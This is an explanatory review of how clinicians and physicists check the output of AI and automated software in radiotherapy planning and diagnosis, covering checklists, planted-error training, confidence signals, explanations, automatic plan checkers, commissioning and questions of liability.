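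But all eight physicists used the checklist second, after they had reviewed ten plans from the system and become familiar with its reports. The researchers acknowledge that practice could explain some of the improvement. The second set of plans may also have been easier.

In a survey, 80% of the physicists said the checklist was too long, and many of its items repeated checks they already made. The researchers cut it to 18 items, keeping the checks for failures of automated planning and removing most of what an ordinary plan review covers. They intended the shorter list to supplement that review.

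To avoid the problem of order, they tested the short checklist by random assignment, with fourteen senior medical physics residents taking part. The six with the checklist found 21 of 30 errors (70%), and the eight without it found 21 of 40 (53%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The groups were uneven because some residents assigned to the checklist dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The paper gives the average for the unaided residents as 2.9 errors each, although 21 errors among eight people is 2.6. If 2.9 were right, the gap would be 12 percentage points instead of 17.

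The researchers describe the improvement as similar for both checklists, but they tested the long one only on physicists and the short one only on residents, so they can't say which works better. Experience mattered for one error, a wrong target, which all eight physicists noticed when they had a checklist but only one of the six residents did. A resident who uses a checklist to check the target still has to know which lymph nodes belong in it.

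Participants said the checklists did not lengthen their reviews, most of which took under 30 minutes, but these were their own estimates. The results do not include false alarms. Half the plans contained errors, far more than in a clinic, where ticking the items could become a habit.

### Practice on planted errors

Practice cases show reviewers what an error looks like instead of just naming it. *AAPM WGPE report 394* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, presents simulated errors as a way for physicists to learn to recognise hazards they rarely encounter and to make mistakes without putting patients at risk.

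*Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes an online workshop at the association's 2021 meeting, where some of the same physicists had already tried this. More than 100 people took part and had 20 minutes to review each of two mock cases. In the first, the patient had an undocumented pacemaker that would receive more than 5 Gy. The second was a high-precision spine treatment whose errors included a wrongly drawn target and an inconsistent prescription.

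Detection rates for the individual errors ranged from 21% to 92%. Participants tended to find the more dangerous errors more often, but the correlation was weak (0.4), so a clinic can't assume that the errors its physicists miss are minor.

Of the 53 people who gave feedback, 96% agreed that the cases were an effective training tool. The workshop could not show whether participants found more errors afterwards, because it measured detection only once and had no untrained group for comparison. It also did not follow participants back to their clinics, so its results are no evidence that the practice carries over to real work. Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, funded the workshop.

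Some of the benefit seems likely to carry over to routine reviews, since a physicist who has missed a pacemaker in a mock case will probably look for one next time. But after the workshop she returns to plans that are almost all sound, so the benefit may not last. To find out, a clinic could add flawed plans to its routine reviews without warning, before the training and again some months later, with safeguards to keep those plans away from patients. The chart-round study used a similar method, but without training.

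The developers of the checklist planned to give new users of the planning system an entrance test, in which they would review practice plans containing planted errors. Anyone who missed an error would get more training. The test can show that a user is able to find those errors when she expects them.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal indicates which outputs are most likely to be wrong, so the reviewer can spend more time on them. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests displaying uncertainty for contours, but the randomised evidence on such signals concerns written diagnoses.

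In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six fictitious patients. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into those for three of the patients. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, followed by a score and a traffic light for each recommendation.

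The score was the average confidence of three language models from different families. In the design that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light was red if the score fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians in the trial who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points compared with unaltered advice. The signals may therefore recover about half of that loss, although this is a rough comparison between separate groups of physicians.

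An average can't show whether the signals also made physicians reject more correct advice. Suppose scores rose by 15 points for the three patients with flawed advice and stayed the same for the other three. The average gain would be 7.5 points. It would also be 7.5 if scores rose by 20 points for the first three patients and fell by 5 for the others. In a clinic where only one recommendation in ten is flawed, the first pattern would raise average scores by 1.5 points, but the second would lower them by 2.5. A hospital would need separate results for flawed and correct advice to tell whether the signals help.

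Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gives them a kind of second check, based on assessments by three models. According to the registered design, one of the three was GPT-5.1, which had produced the recommendations, so the check was not fully independent. The errors that the researchers inserted may also have been easier for the models to detect than their own mistakes. Because physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't separate their effects.

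Prompts that work in a small pilot can fail in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* is about six tools that researchers built into electronic health records to encourage doctors to follow a guideline for older adults with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomised trial found no effect. Although those tools were for prescribing, not for reviewing AI output, the result is a good reason to test the traffic light in a working clinic before relying on it.

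### Explanations

An explanation could let a reviewer check the software's reasoning as well as its answer, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Early trials often used pictures that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the software. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported in JAMA that such pictures did not significantly reduce the harm a biased AI model did to clinicians' diagnoses.

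Highlighting also added little in one of the more reliable trials covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and highlighting. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and then to 88.5% with the highlighting, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Because the highlighting came last, any benefit from practice should have made it look more helpful than it was.

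Language models can give reasons in words, which may be easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. The first group had no AI advice. GPT-4 gave the second a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 patients from a brief description and at least one scan.

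In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the model, or the same as the model's first choice if it gave a list. The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Form of advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
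| List of five | 65% for first choice | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 points better than a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. The radiologists repeated the model's wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as without it. They did better mainly because the model was right more often and they accepted a larger share of its correct answers. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would tend to raise their scores.

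The researchers tried two ways of removing the effect of better advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was right, but had no significant advantage when they looked only at patients for whom all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong.

The list of five protected radiologists least from wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named diseases can look complete, so the reader stops considering others. That is plausible, but the model was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 patients, depending on the form of advice, and not always about the same ones. Radiologists might have made some of the list's mistakes without its advice.

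A written explanation is itself an output of the model. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, in which case they are little help in verifying it. A radiologist can still compare the stated reasons with the scan, for example by checking whether a mass has the sharp edge that the explanation describes. But she is then checking only the stated reasons, which may have had nothing to do with how the model produced its answer.

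Experience seems to help people judge an AI's explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady, but medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to defer to wrong advice.

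### Judging before seeing the software's answer

According to Columbia DBMI, the physicians in the skin study deferred more to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment, particularly if it came with a written explanation. The article doesn't give the size of this effect.

A reviewer who makes her own judgment before seeing the software's answer will notice if the two disagree, but she may also hold on to her own mistake. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions significantly improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Seeing the software's answer first also leaves a doctor more exposed to its errors, so the better order depends partly on whether the doctor or the software is more often right.

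Forming an initial judgment doesn't ensure that people reconsider it properly either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgment, or that they had another or no clear reason. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Citing an overlooked finding suggests that a resident looked at the image again, but a change in confidence based on trust in the AI may just reflect reassurance.

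None of these sources measures how much time judging first would take. For contours, the Beijing test allows a rough estimate. Oncologists needed 41 minutes to draw outlines by hand, and starting from the new software's outlines saved them 24. Drawing every outline by hand first would cancel that saving, even before the time spent comparing the two versions. Doing it for one patient in ten would add about 4 minutes per patient on average and preserve about 20 of the 24. Only those patients would benefit directly, but the comparison would show how much the software was influencing the outlines the clinic approved.

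A quicker version is possible for a finished plan. Before opening it, the physicist could write down the dose and margins that the protocol requires for the patient. This would take a minute or two and might have prompted the two prostate reviewers who never mentioned margins to consider them. It would not have helped the other three tell right margins from wrong ones, and the trials of diagnostic advice don't show whether it would work for plans.

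### Checking everything or only part

Review takes time even when the software makes few mistakes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make it quicker with a screen that showed each section of a draft report beside a chart of the relevant data. A language model drafted the reports, which described how well patients with long-term illnesses were following their treatment. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts.

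The physicians rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant as good as their usual handwritten or typed reports. They changed only about 8% of the content and identified no safety-critical problems, but their average rating for time saved was 4.79, which means they noticed no improvement. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which the physicians checked all of each report, however good the draft was, because they remained responsible for it.

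This is a plausible account of how liability affects review, but the study doesn't establish it. The time savings are the physicians' ratings rather than measurements, and one of the three gave a 4 while another gave more than 5. The researchers also didn't vary who was liable. The physicians might have checked everything because the system was new to them, in which case they would probably speed up later. The researchers didn't plant errors either, so the study can't show how many mistakes a full check would catch.

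Zhang and colleagues want future systems to support *selective verification*, in which reviewers concentrate on the parts most likely to be wrong. If nobody reviews the rest, the detection rate depends on both the software's selection and the reviewer, as it does in automated cervical screening.

Suppose a program flags 100 of a clinic's 1,000 plans, and those 100 contain 15 of the 20 errors. If the physicist has more time for each flagged plan and catches 90% of their errors, she finds 13.5 of the 20, or about 67%. That matches the share she found by reviewing every plan, with a tenth as many reviews. But if the flagged plans contain only 10 of the errors, she finds 45% of the total at the same 90% catch rate. The safety of selective checking therefore depends on how many of the errors are in the flagged plans, so a clinic has to test the program by checking unflagged plans as well.

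In a larger study, a physician who had not seen the patient did the whole review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients by text about their symptoms but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician edits both and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

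The researchers designed the review screen with ten physicians. It shows the full interview on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right, so the reviewer can compare the note with what the patient wrote. Omissions are harder to spot. In an example from the study, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and a transcript of the patient's answers might not show that either.

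In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, reviewing physicians made better final decisions when they worked from the AI's notes than from notes by clinicians who, like the AI, could not give patients advice. Reviewing the AI's work also took physicians less time than full consultations took in earlier research. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates how well clinicians perform, because they do not normally interview patients under that restriction.

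The two studies' results on time conflict less than they seem to, because the physicians in the Google study avoided an entire interview, whereas those who reviewed the treatment reports avoided only some writing. Neither study measured the benefit of the screen separately. The Google study compared different sources of notes, so a plainer screen might have worked just as well.

### Preventing the error instead of looking for it

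After the prostate experiment, in which neither labels nor an extra outline helped physicists judge target margins, the participants discussed what might work better. Court and colleagues list their six proposals in approximate order of likely effectiveness:

1. Each clinic sets default margins, so users rarely need to type one.
2. The request form warns users who change a default that margin errors are hard to catch later.
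3. Reviewers use a checklist of high-risk items.
4. Users get a tool that verifies margins automatically in their own planning system.
5. Training prepares users for the difficulty of judging margins by eye and for small differences between planning systems.
6. The user guide contains warnings.

The order reflects the participants' judgment, and Court and colleagues say further work is needed to establish how effective each proposal is. The developers are adding the first two to the planning system. Like the earlier redesign of the lymph-node form, these changes apply while someone is entering the request, before the software has built a plan from any mistake in it.

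A wrong default would affect every patient until someone noticed, whereas a typing mistake affects one, so a clinic would have to check its defaults carefully at commissioning and after every protocol change. The alert could also lose its effect if it appeared too often. Court and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue and want alerts to appear when the user can act on them.

Ranking the checklist above automatic verification is questionable for margins. A checklist might have reminded the two physicists who ignored margins to look at them. The other three looked but couldn't reliably tell right margins from wrong ones. They needed a better measurement, which a program could provide if it allowed for the normal differences between planning systems.

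The low rank for training and manuals has more support. Court and colleagues note that training reaches only the people who attend, and those people forget the details over time. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents went through all the training material, even though they had volunteered for a study of the system. A warning deep in a manual would probably reach even fewer users.

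## Whether an output can be approved without seeing how it was made

A clinic that can't inspect the inner workings of its planning software can still test it by comparing its output with a result from another source. The table describes six ways to do this.

| Test | How it works | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dose recalculation | A second program takes the machine settings from the finished plan and computes the dose again | A faulty beam model or dose calculation | A wrong outline, margin or prescription; a fault in the treatment machine |
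| Phantom measurement | Staff treat a phantom, a dummy patient with detectors inside, and compare the measured dose with the planned one | The same calculation faults, plus faults in the machine | A wrong outline, margin or prescription |
| Commissioning on known cases | Before first use, staff run the software on cases for which they already have good answers | Faults that are common in the clinic's patients | Rare faults |
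| Retesting after updates | Staff run the same cases again and compare the results | Changes in how the software behaves | Faults that both versions share |
| Automatic plan checker | A program compares the plan with the prescription, the treatment record and the clinic's rules | Mismatches and broken rules | Errors that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Second contouring model | Another model outlines the same scan | Outlines on which the two models disagree | Mistakes that both models make |

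Recalculation and phantom measurement are most useful for errors that aren't visible in the output, such as a beam model that shows 60 Gy when the machine will deliver 54. Plan checkers deal with errors that can be found only by comparing the output with another source. A second contouring model is used to find errors that a person could also find on the scan. Commissioning and retesting can reveal all these kinds of error, but only in the cases that staff happen to test.

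### A correct calculation of a wrong plan

Suppose the software places the lower end of a man's prostate 10 mm too high. It then adds the correct 6 mm margin, so the planning target volume ends 4 mm above the true lower end. The plan gives 60 Gy to the middle of the target, but only 45 Gy to the lowest point of the prostate.

The physicist sends the plan to a second program, which calculates 59.8 Gy in the middle and 45.2 Gy at the lowest point. The two programs agree to within 1%, and the American practice guideline allows 5%, so the plan passes. She then delivers it to a phantom, and the detectors confirm the calculation. Every figure is correct, but the man will still get too little radiation at the bottom of his prostate. Neither test catches this because neither compares the outline with the scan.

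The prostate plans with 3 mm margins would have passed for the same reason. But in Panama the calculation itself was wrong, so a recalculation would have shown that the treatment times were doubled.

### Clinics' own measurements and an outside audit

Before treatment, clinics typically check each plan for intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT, which varies the beam's strength across the target) or volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT) by either measuring the dose or recalculating it. The main drawbacks of measuring are uncertainty in setting up the equipment and the time needed on the treatment machine, according to *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (2023).

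Stephen Kry, a physicist at MD Anderson, and his colleagues studied how well clinics' own checks predicted the result of an outside audit. Hospitals that want to join certain clinical trials must first treat a phantom from the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), which audits the accuracy of their radiotherapy. The head and neck phantom contains two targets, an organ to be spared, and small detectors and film that record the dose.

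*Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (2014) compared clinics' own checks with audit results for 855 phantom treatments between 2003 and 2013. The clinics' checks had flagged only 2% to 18% of the treatments that failed the audit, depending on how the researchers interpreted the clinics' reports. Sensitivity ranged from 3% to 54% across measurement methods, but for the devices they evaluated, no pass mark gave both good sensitivity and good specificity.

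These figures may be somewhat unfair to the clinics. If a plan failed a physicist's own measurement, the physicist could have corrected it before treating the phantom, and the comparison would not count that as a success. A phantom can also fail because staff positioned it badly, which measuring the plan can't reveal.

Positioning is unlikely to explain most of the failures, though. Kry presented *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* in 2018 and published it in full in 2019. The presentation covered 337 phantom treatments, 18 of which failed the audit. The clinics' own measurements had flagged one of the 18 (6%), while recalculation from the plan files flagged 13 (72%), so something in most of the failing plans was detectable without a phantom.

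With only 18 failures, recalculation's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 88%. Recalculation also flagged more of the treatments that had passed. It still did better than measurement when both kinds of mistake were counted, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.60. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither method detected smaller errors well.

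A clinic can't assume that its own second calculation would find 72% of failures. IROC did these recalculations with beam models it had built for each class of machine from its own reference measurements. A clinic that gives its second program the same beam data as its planning system has a much less independent check.

More recent audits suggest that the underlying problem remained. *Characterizing the interplay of treatment parameters and complexity* (2023) reports that 92% of 1,542 head and neck phantom treatments between 2012 and 2020 passed, with no significant improvement over time. More complex plans failed more often. A computer model predicted the results with 98% accuracy, but predicting that every phantom would pass would have been about 92% accurate.

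Harder treatments fail audits more often. *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine* reports that 22% of spine phantoms and 15% of moving lung phantoms failed between July 2013 and August 2019. These audits measure how often the delivered dose was unacceptable but don't repeat the comparison with clinics' own checks, so the 2% to 18% figures may not describe current equipment.

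Measurement would still be necessary even with better recalculation. The treatment machine shapes its beam with movable metal leaves, and a second program that works from the plan calculates the dose as if the leaves will be in their planned positions. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, researchers deliberately shifted the leaves. Random shifts of up to 2 mm changed the average target dose by at most 2.8% in the head and neck plan. Only a measurement or the machine's own log would reveal this small change.

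### Programs that check the plan

Automatic plan checkers take over comparisons that people find tedious. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes one that physicists and software engineers built around a commercial planning system. At their clinic, the software allowed staff to attach a prescription for one kind of radiation to a plan that used another.

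The clinic's physicists worked from a 33-item checklist. The new Plan-Checker Tool automated 19 of the items, such as whether the prescribed dose matched the plan and whether the patient was booked on the scheduled machine. It showed these results in 2.6 seconds, compared with 258 seconds for a physicist working by hand. People still had to look for stray contour points and judge image alignment and plan quality.

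Errors in the plan or treatment record delayed 121 treatments in the six months before the tool's release in February 2015 and 48 in the six months after, a fall of 60%. Only four of the later delays involved errors that the tool could have caught. In two of those, the tool had reported whether the plan included a bolus, a layer of material that raises the dose near the skin, but staff had not read the report.

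Physicists found about the same number of errors, roughly five a day before the release and four a day after. Covington and colleagues believe that physicists were finding a larger share of the errors, so fewer reached the treatment room. This fits the figures, but the comparison is of one clinic at two different times, and therapists began using a new checklist of their own two months after the release. The researchers also counted delays, which inconvenience patients but are not wrong treatments.

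The tool couldn't have prevented every such error even if everyone had used it properly. *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* (Clouser, Chen and Rong, 2021) presents a debate between two physicists about whether such programs should replace manual checking. Quan Chen, who argues against replacing it, points out that "you cannot catch an error that you did not foresee," because developers write rules for the errors they already know about.

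He also describes an error made when filling in the chart. Suppose a patient has had radiotherapy before, but the box for previous treatment is empty. A checker that reads only the box will treat him as a new patient. A physicist might know better because she heard about him at a meeting or noticed an old scan from another hospital.

Edward Clouser, arguing for automation, accepts that programs can't replace people yet. He would handle the empty box by giving the program the missing information. He also says that people forget the lessons of an incident, whereas a rule stays in the code, and that planners can run a checker themselves before the plan reaches the physicist. Chen agrees that programs should compare structured data such as doses and beam settings, so the two disagree mainly about how far automation can go beyond that.

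Chen's warning about maintenance matters for closed products. A checker depends on the names and settings a clinic uses, so a change in either can break one of its rules without anyone noticing. The clinic therefore has a second program to retest after every update.

### A second model as a check on the first

Checking outlines is harder to automate because there is no correct number to compare them with. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026), a narrative review, says the work still relies heavily on physicians and dosimetrists, partly because an outline can match a reference well and still be clinically unacceptable.

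One way to check a software-drawn outline is to have another model outline the same scan and flag large disagreements. *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* (Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues, 2022) tested this for six structures in patients with cervical cancer. It compared outlines from two models trained on different sets of scans, using the surface Dice score.

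The method detected 68% to 90% of unacceptable outlines, depending on the structure, and passed 94% to 99% of acceptable ones. These results counted surfaces within 2 mm of each other as matching and used the threshold that gave the most correct decisions. When the researchers lowered the threshold for raising an alarm to catch at least 95% of unacceptable outlines, the share of acceptable outlines passed fell to 46% for the lymph nodes beside the aorta but stayed at 97% for the kidneys.

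The number of false alarms added by that extra sensitivity depends on how rare bad outlines are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bladder outlines are unacceptable. At the first threshold, the method would find about 16 of them and raise 29 false alarms. At the more sensitive threshold, it would find 19 and raise about 274 false alarms. Rhee and colleagues argue that false alarms matter little here, because the user sees both outlines and can quickly choose the better one. That seems reasonable for a few alarms a day, but less so if more than a quarter of the outlines trigger one.

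The results are probably somewhat optimistic. The second model was trained on 49 of the 87 test scans, so its outlines on those were unusually good. Doctors had deliberately drawn most of the unacceptable outlines badly, because real failures were too rare. The models also shared a contouring guideline, so if the guideline put a boundary in the wrong place, both would probably repeat the error and the method would miss it. The researchers conclude that experts must still review every outline.

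Newer methods are meant to direct that review to the errors that matter most. For example, *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction* (2025) uses the predicted radiation dose to help people review automatic outlines of organs in the brain. Such a method could give low priority to an imperfect edge in a region that will receive almost no radiation.

### What commissioning can establish

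A clinic that tests contouring software on 20 local cases per protocol, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends, should notice if the software generally draws an organ badly, but may easily miss a rare failure. The clinic would need about 300 cases to be 95% sure of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects one patient in 100.

The College also wants clinics to use the results to define a scope of use, meaning the kinds of patient, scan and treatment for which the software has passed. A clinic might exclude people with artificial hips, for instance, if the software did badly on them.

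A model that has passed these tests may need testing again. The College says a retrained model should get a new version number and another evaluation. Even without retraining, a model can behave differently after a change in hardware, supporting software or available memory, and an update to the CT scanner may alter the images without anyone considering the effect on the contouring software. Clinics should keep the software's original output files, because moving them between systems can erase the record of which version drew the outlines.

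### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers say that doctors can justifiably rely on carefully tested software without knowing how it works. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already does this with drugs. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. They have also adopted treatments that had convincing explanations but later turned out not to work, so London considers careful testing a better guide than a plausible explanation.

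Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that someone can be justified in believing a program's result if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, the program's track record and expert knowledge of the field. They add that a justified belief in the result doesn't by itself settle what a doctor should do for the patient.

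The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. A good drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas many tests of contouring software measure how closely one outline matches another. A tablet also stays the same from year to year, while an update can change how software behaves. In one way the comparison is unfair to software, because a physicist can recalculate and measure a plan before the patient receives it, but nobody can check in advance how a tablet will affect a particular person.

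A harder problem is that reliability is an average, and the oncologist has to approve a plan for one man. Suppose 2% of a clinic's 1,000 automated plans, or 20 plans, contain a serious error. Ten of those 20 are for the 50 patients with hip implants, and the other ten are for the remaining 950 patients. The risk is then 20% for a man with an implant and about 1% for anyone else. An oncologist who knows her patient has an implant can't rely on the 2% average.

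In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) warn that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors occur in high-risk cases. They want doctors to be able to trace each important output to the data and mechanisms behind it. This is a position paper without experimental results, and all three authors list the company healthPrecision as an affiliation.

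In the implant example, the oncologist needs to know how well the software performs on patients with implants. The clinic can find this out by testing it on such patients, so the example doesn't show that she needs to see inside the software. Average reliability can support approving a particular plan if the patient resembles those in the tests and nothing about the plan suggests a problem. The reviewer's job includes confirming both conditions.

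A 1% risk of serious error may be too high if a quick check could reduce it. So an oncologist may be justified in believing that a plan is sound and still be wrong to approve it without spending two minutes checking the target outline.

### What a reviewer would do with a view inside

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should depend on *interpretable* models, whose reasoning a person can follow directly, rather than models nobody can understand. An explanation added to an opaque model must differ from the model somewhere, because otherwise the explanation could replace the model, so it will sometimes misdescribe what the model did. Rudin also argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data has meaningful variables, such as age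 or blood pressure.

Her argument is strong for risk scores, because a doctor can follow a short formula and notice that it has ignored something important about the patient. But even there, interpretability protects against only some errors. In the British general practices, the problem came from the software feeding the wrong data into the QRISK2 formula, not from the formula itself.

A reviewer has less to follow in contouring. A modern model draws the edge of the prostate by combining the brightness of many points in the scan using millions of learned numbers. Seeing those numbers would not help an oncologist tell whether the edge is right, and she can judge it much faster by looking at the scan. The reviewers in the chart-round experiment had about 75 seconds per case, which is too little even to review the plan thoroughly.

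A simpler view of the process, such as a map of where the model is uncertain, might be more useful. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (2026) notes that contouring models often lack reliable measures of confidence. *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy* (Mody, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Leiden, found that models' uncertainty estimates often corresponded poorly to their actual errors. A map based on such estimates could direct an oncologist to a correct edge of a contour while marking a wrong one as safe.

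Mody trained a model to be more uncertain where it was wrong, which improved the match between its uncertainty and its errors. The usual way of making a model's confidence more accurate overall did not necessarily help people find errors. Mody's thesis also notes that showing uncertainty for every point in a scan may overwhelm a clinician, while a single figure for a whole organ doesn't show where to look.

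Trials of written explanations also give reason for caution. Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning repeated its wrong answers about as often as those who saw only its diagnosis.

Some facts about how a plan was made would take only seconds to check, such as the margin, the prescription entered, the software version and which structures a person edited. The software's maker can display these without revealing any code, and doing so would expose certain errors that are now hard to see. Displaying them may not be enough, though. In the prostate experiment, the target's name indicated whether the margin was standard, and two of the five physicists still said nothing about margins.

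Full access to the code would mainly help people who have more time than the reviewer. In Panama, outside experts could reproduce the error but not fully explain it. With the code, an investigator might have found the cause, and an independent tester might have found it before the software went on sale. Opening the code could therefore make the software safer without improving the reviewer's check of each plan.

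### When the promise of review excuses a weak product

Ben Green thinks requiring human review can itself do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions. He argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to let the public examine their case.

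He was writing about government, but the clearance of the Radiation Planning Assistant raises a similar concern, because the clearance relied on users to correct poor target outlines without any measurement of how well they do so. If users leave most of each error in place, as the physicians in Essen did, the clearance depends partly on a safeguard that doesn't work as intended.

Green's claim is too strong for some clinical tasks. Clinicians were able to correct outlines from OSAIRIS, and their edits removed most of the error. The claim fits other tasks much better, such as judging a target margin by eye or noticing a faulty beam model on a dose map. The statement that "a professional will review the output" does not distinguish between these tasks.

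His proposed remedy also works for medicine. A maker that relies on users to correct a certain kind of error could plant such errors and report how many the users find. The trial could be small, since the prostate experiment needed only five physicists and 20 plans to show that review of margins was unreliable. The main objection is that results from one group of users may not apply to another, so a hospital would still have to test its own staff.

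### Who takes the blame

The person who signs may also be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account of accidents in aviation and nuclear power, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

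The Panama case partly fits this account, since the court punished two physicists while prosecutors did not charge the hospital or its oncologists. But the manufacturer also faced some consequences, and the physicists had changed their method without testing it, so their closeness to the machine was not the only reason to blame them.

There is a good argument for naming one responsible person anyway. If the oncologist, the physicist, the hospital and the software company all share responsibility, each can assume that someone else has checked the outline. A named signatory has a clear duty to look and the authority to refuse. The Royal College of Radiologists takes this position on automatic contours, telling departments to be clear about who has overall responsibility for checking and editing them.

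A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer is clear about their responsibility. In the hazard tests of the automated planning system, several physicists were formally responsible for the outlines they approved but believed that contouring wasn't part of their job.

It would be fairer to match responsibility to what each person could have found. An oncologist who approves an outline that obviously misses part of the prostate should be held responsible, because she could have seen the error. If the fault is in the beam model, the physicists who commissioned the system and the company that supplied it were much better placed to find it. The oncologist who signs would still make the final decision and have a duty to stop the treatment if she had any reason to doubt the plan, but she would not be responsible for every earlier decision.

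Jurors may not draw these distinctions. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a fictional radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When no AI was involved, about 56% of those who read about the brain bleed sided with the patient. That rose to about 73% when an AI system had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was about 50%, not clearly different from the result without AI. The lung cancer case showed a similar pattern.

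These results suggest that a radiologist who wrongly overrules the software faces more blame than one who never used it. That gives her a reason to follow the AI's marks even when she doubts them, which could lead to unnecessary tests for patients. When the software had made the same mistake as the radiologist, this did little to protect her from blame. An oncologist who approves a wrong outline is in a position closer to this second case, although the fictional radiologist had missed a disease, not signed a document that the software produced.

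In a second experiment, published in 2026, members of the same team varied the order of work. Participants blamed the radiologist less if she had read the scan on her own before rereading it with the AI's result. In both experiments, each participant judged a short written story alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so the percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts. The direction of the effect could still influence how hospitals organise the work. Reading every scan twice might protect a radiologist in court, but it would take some of the time many hospitals buy the software to save.
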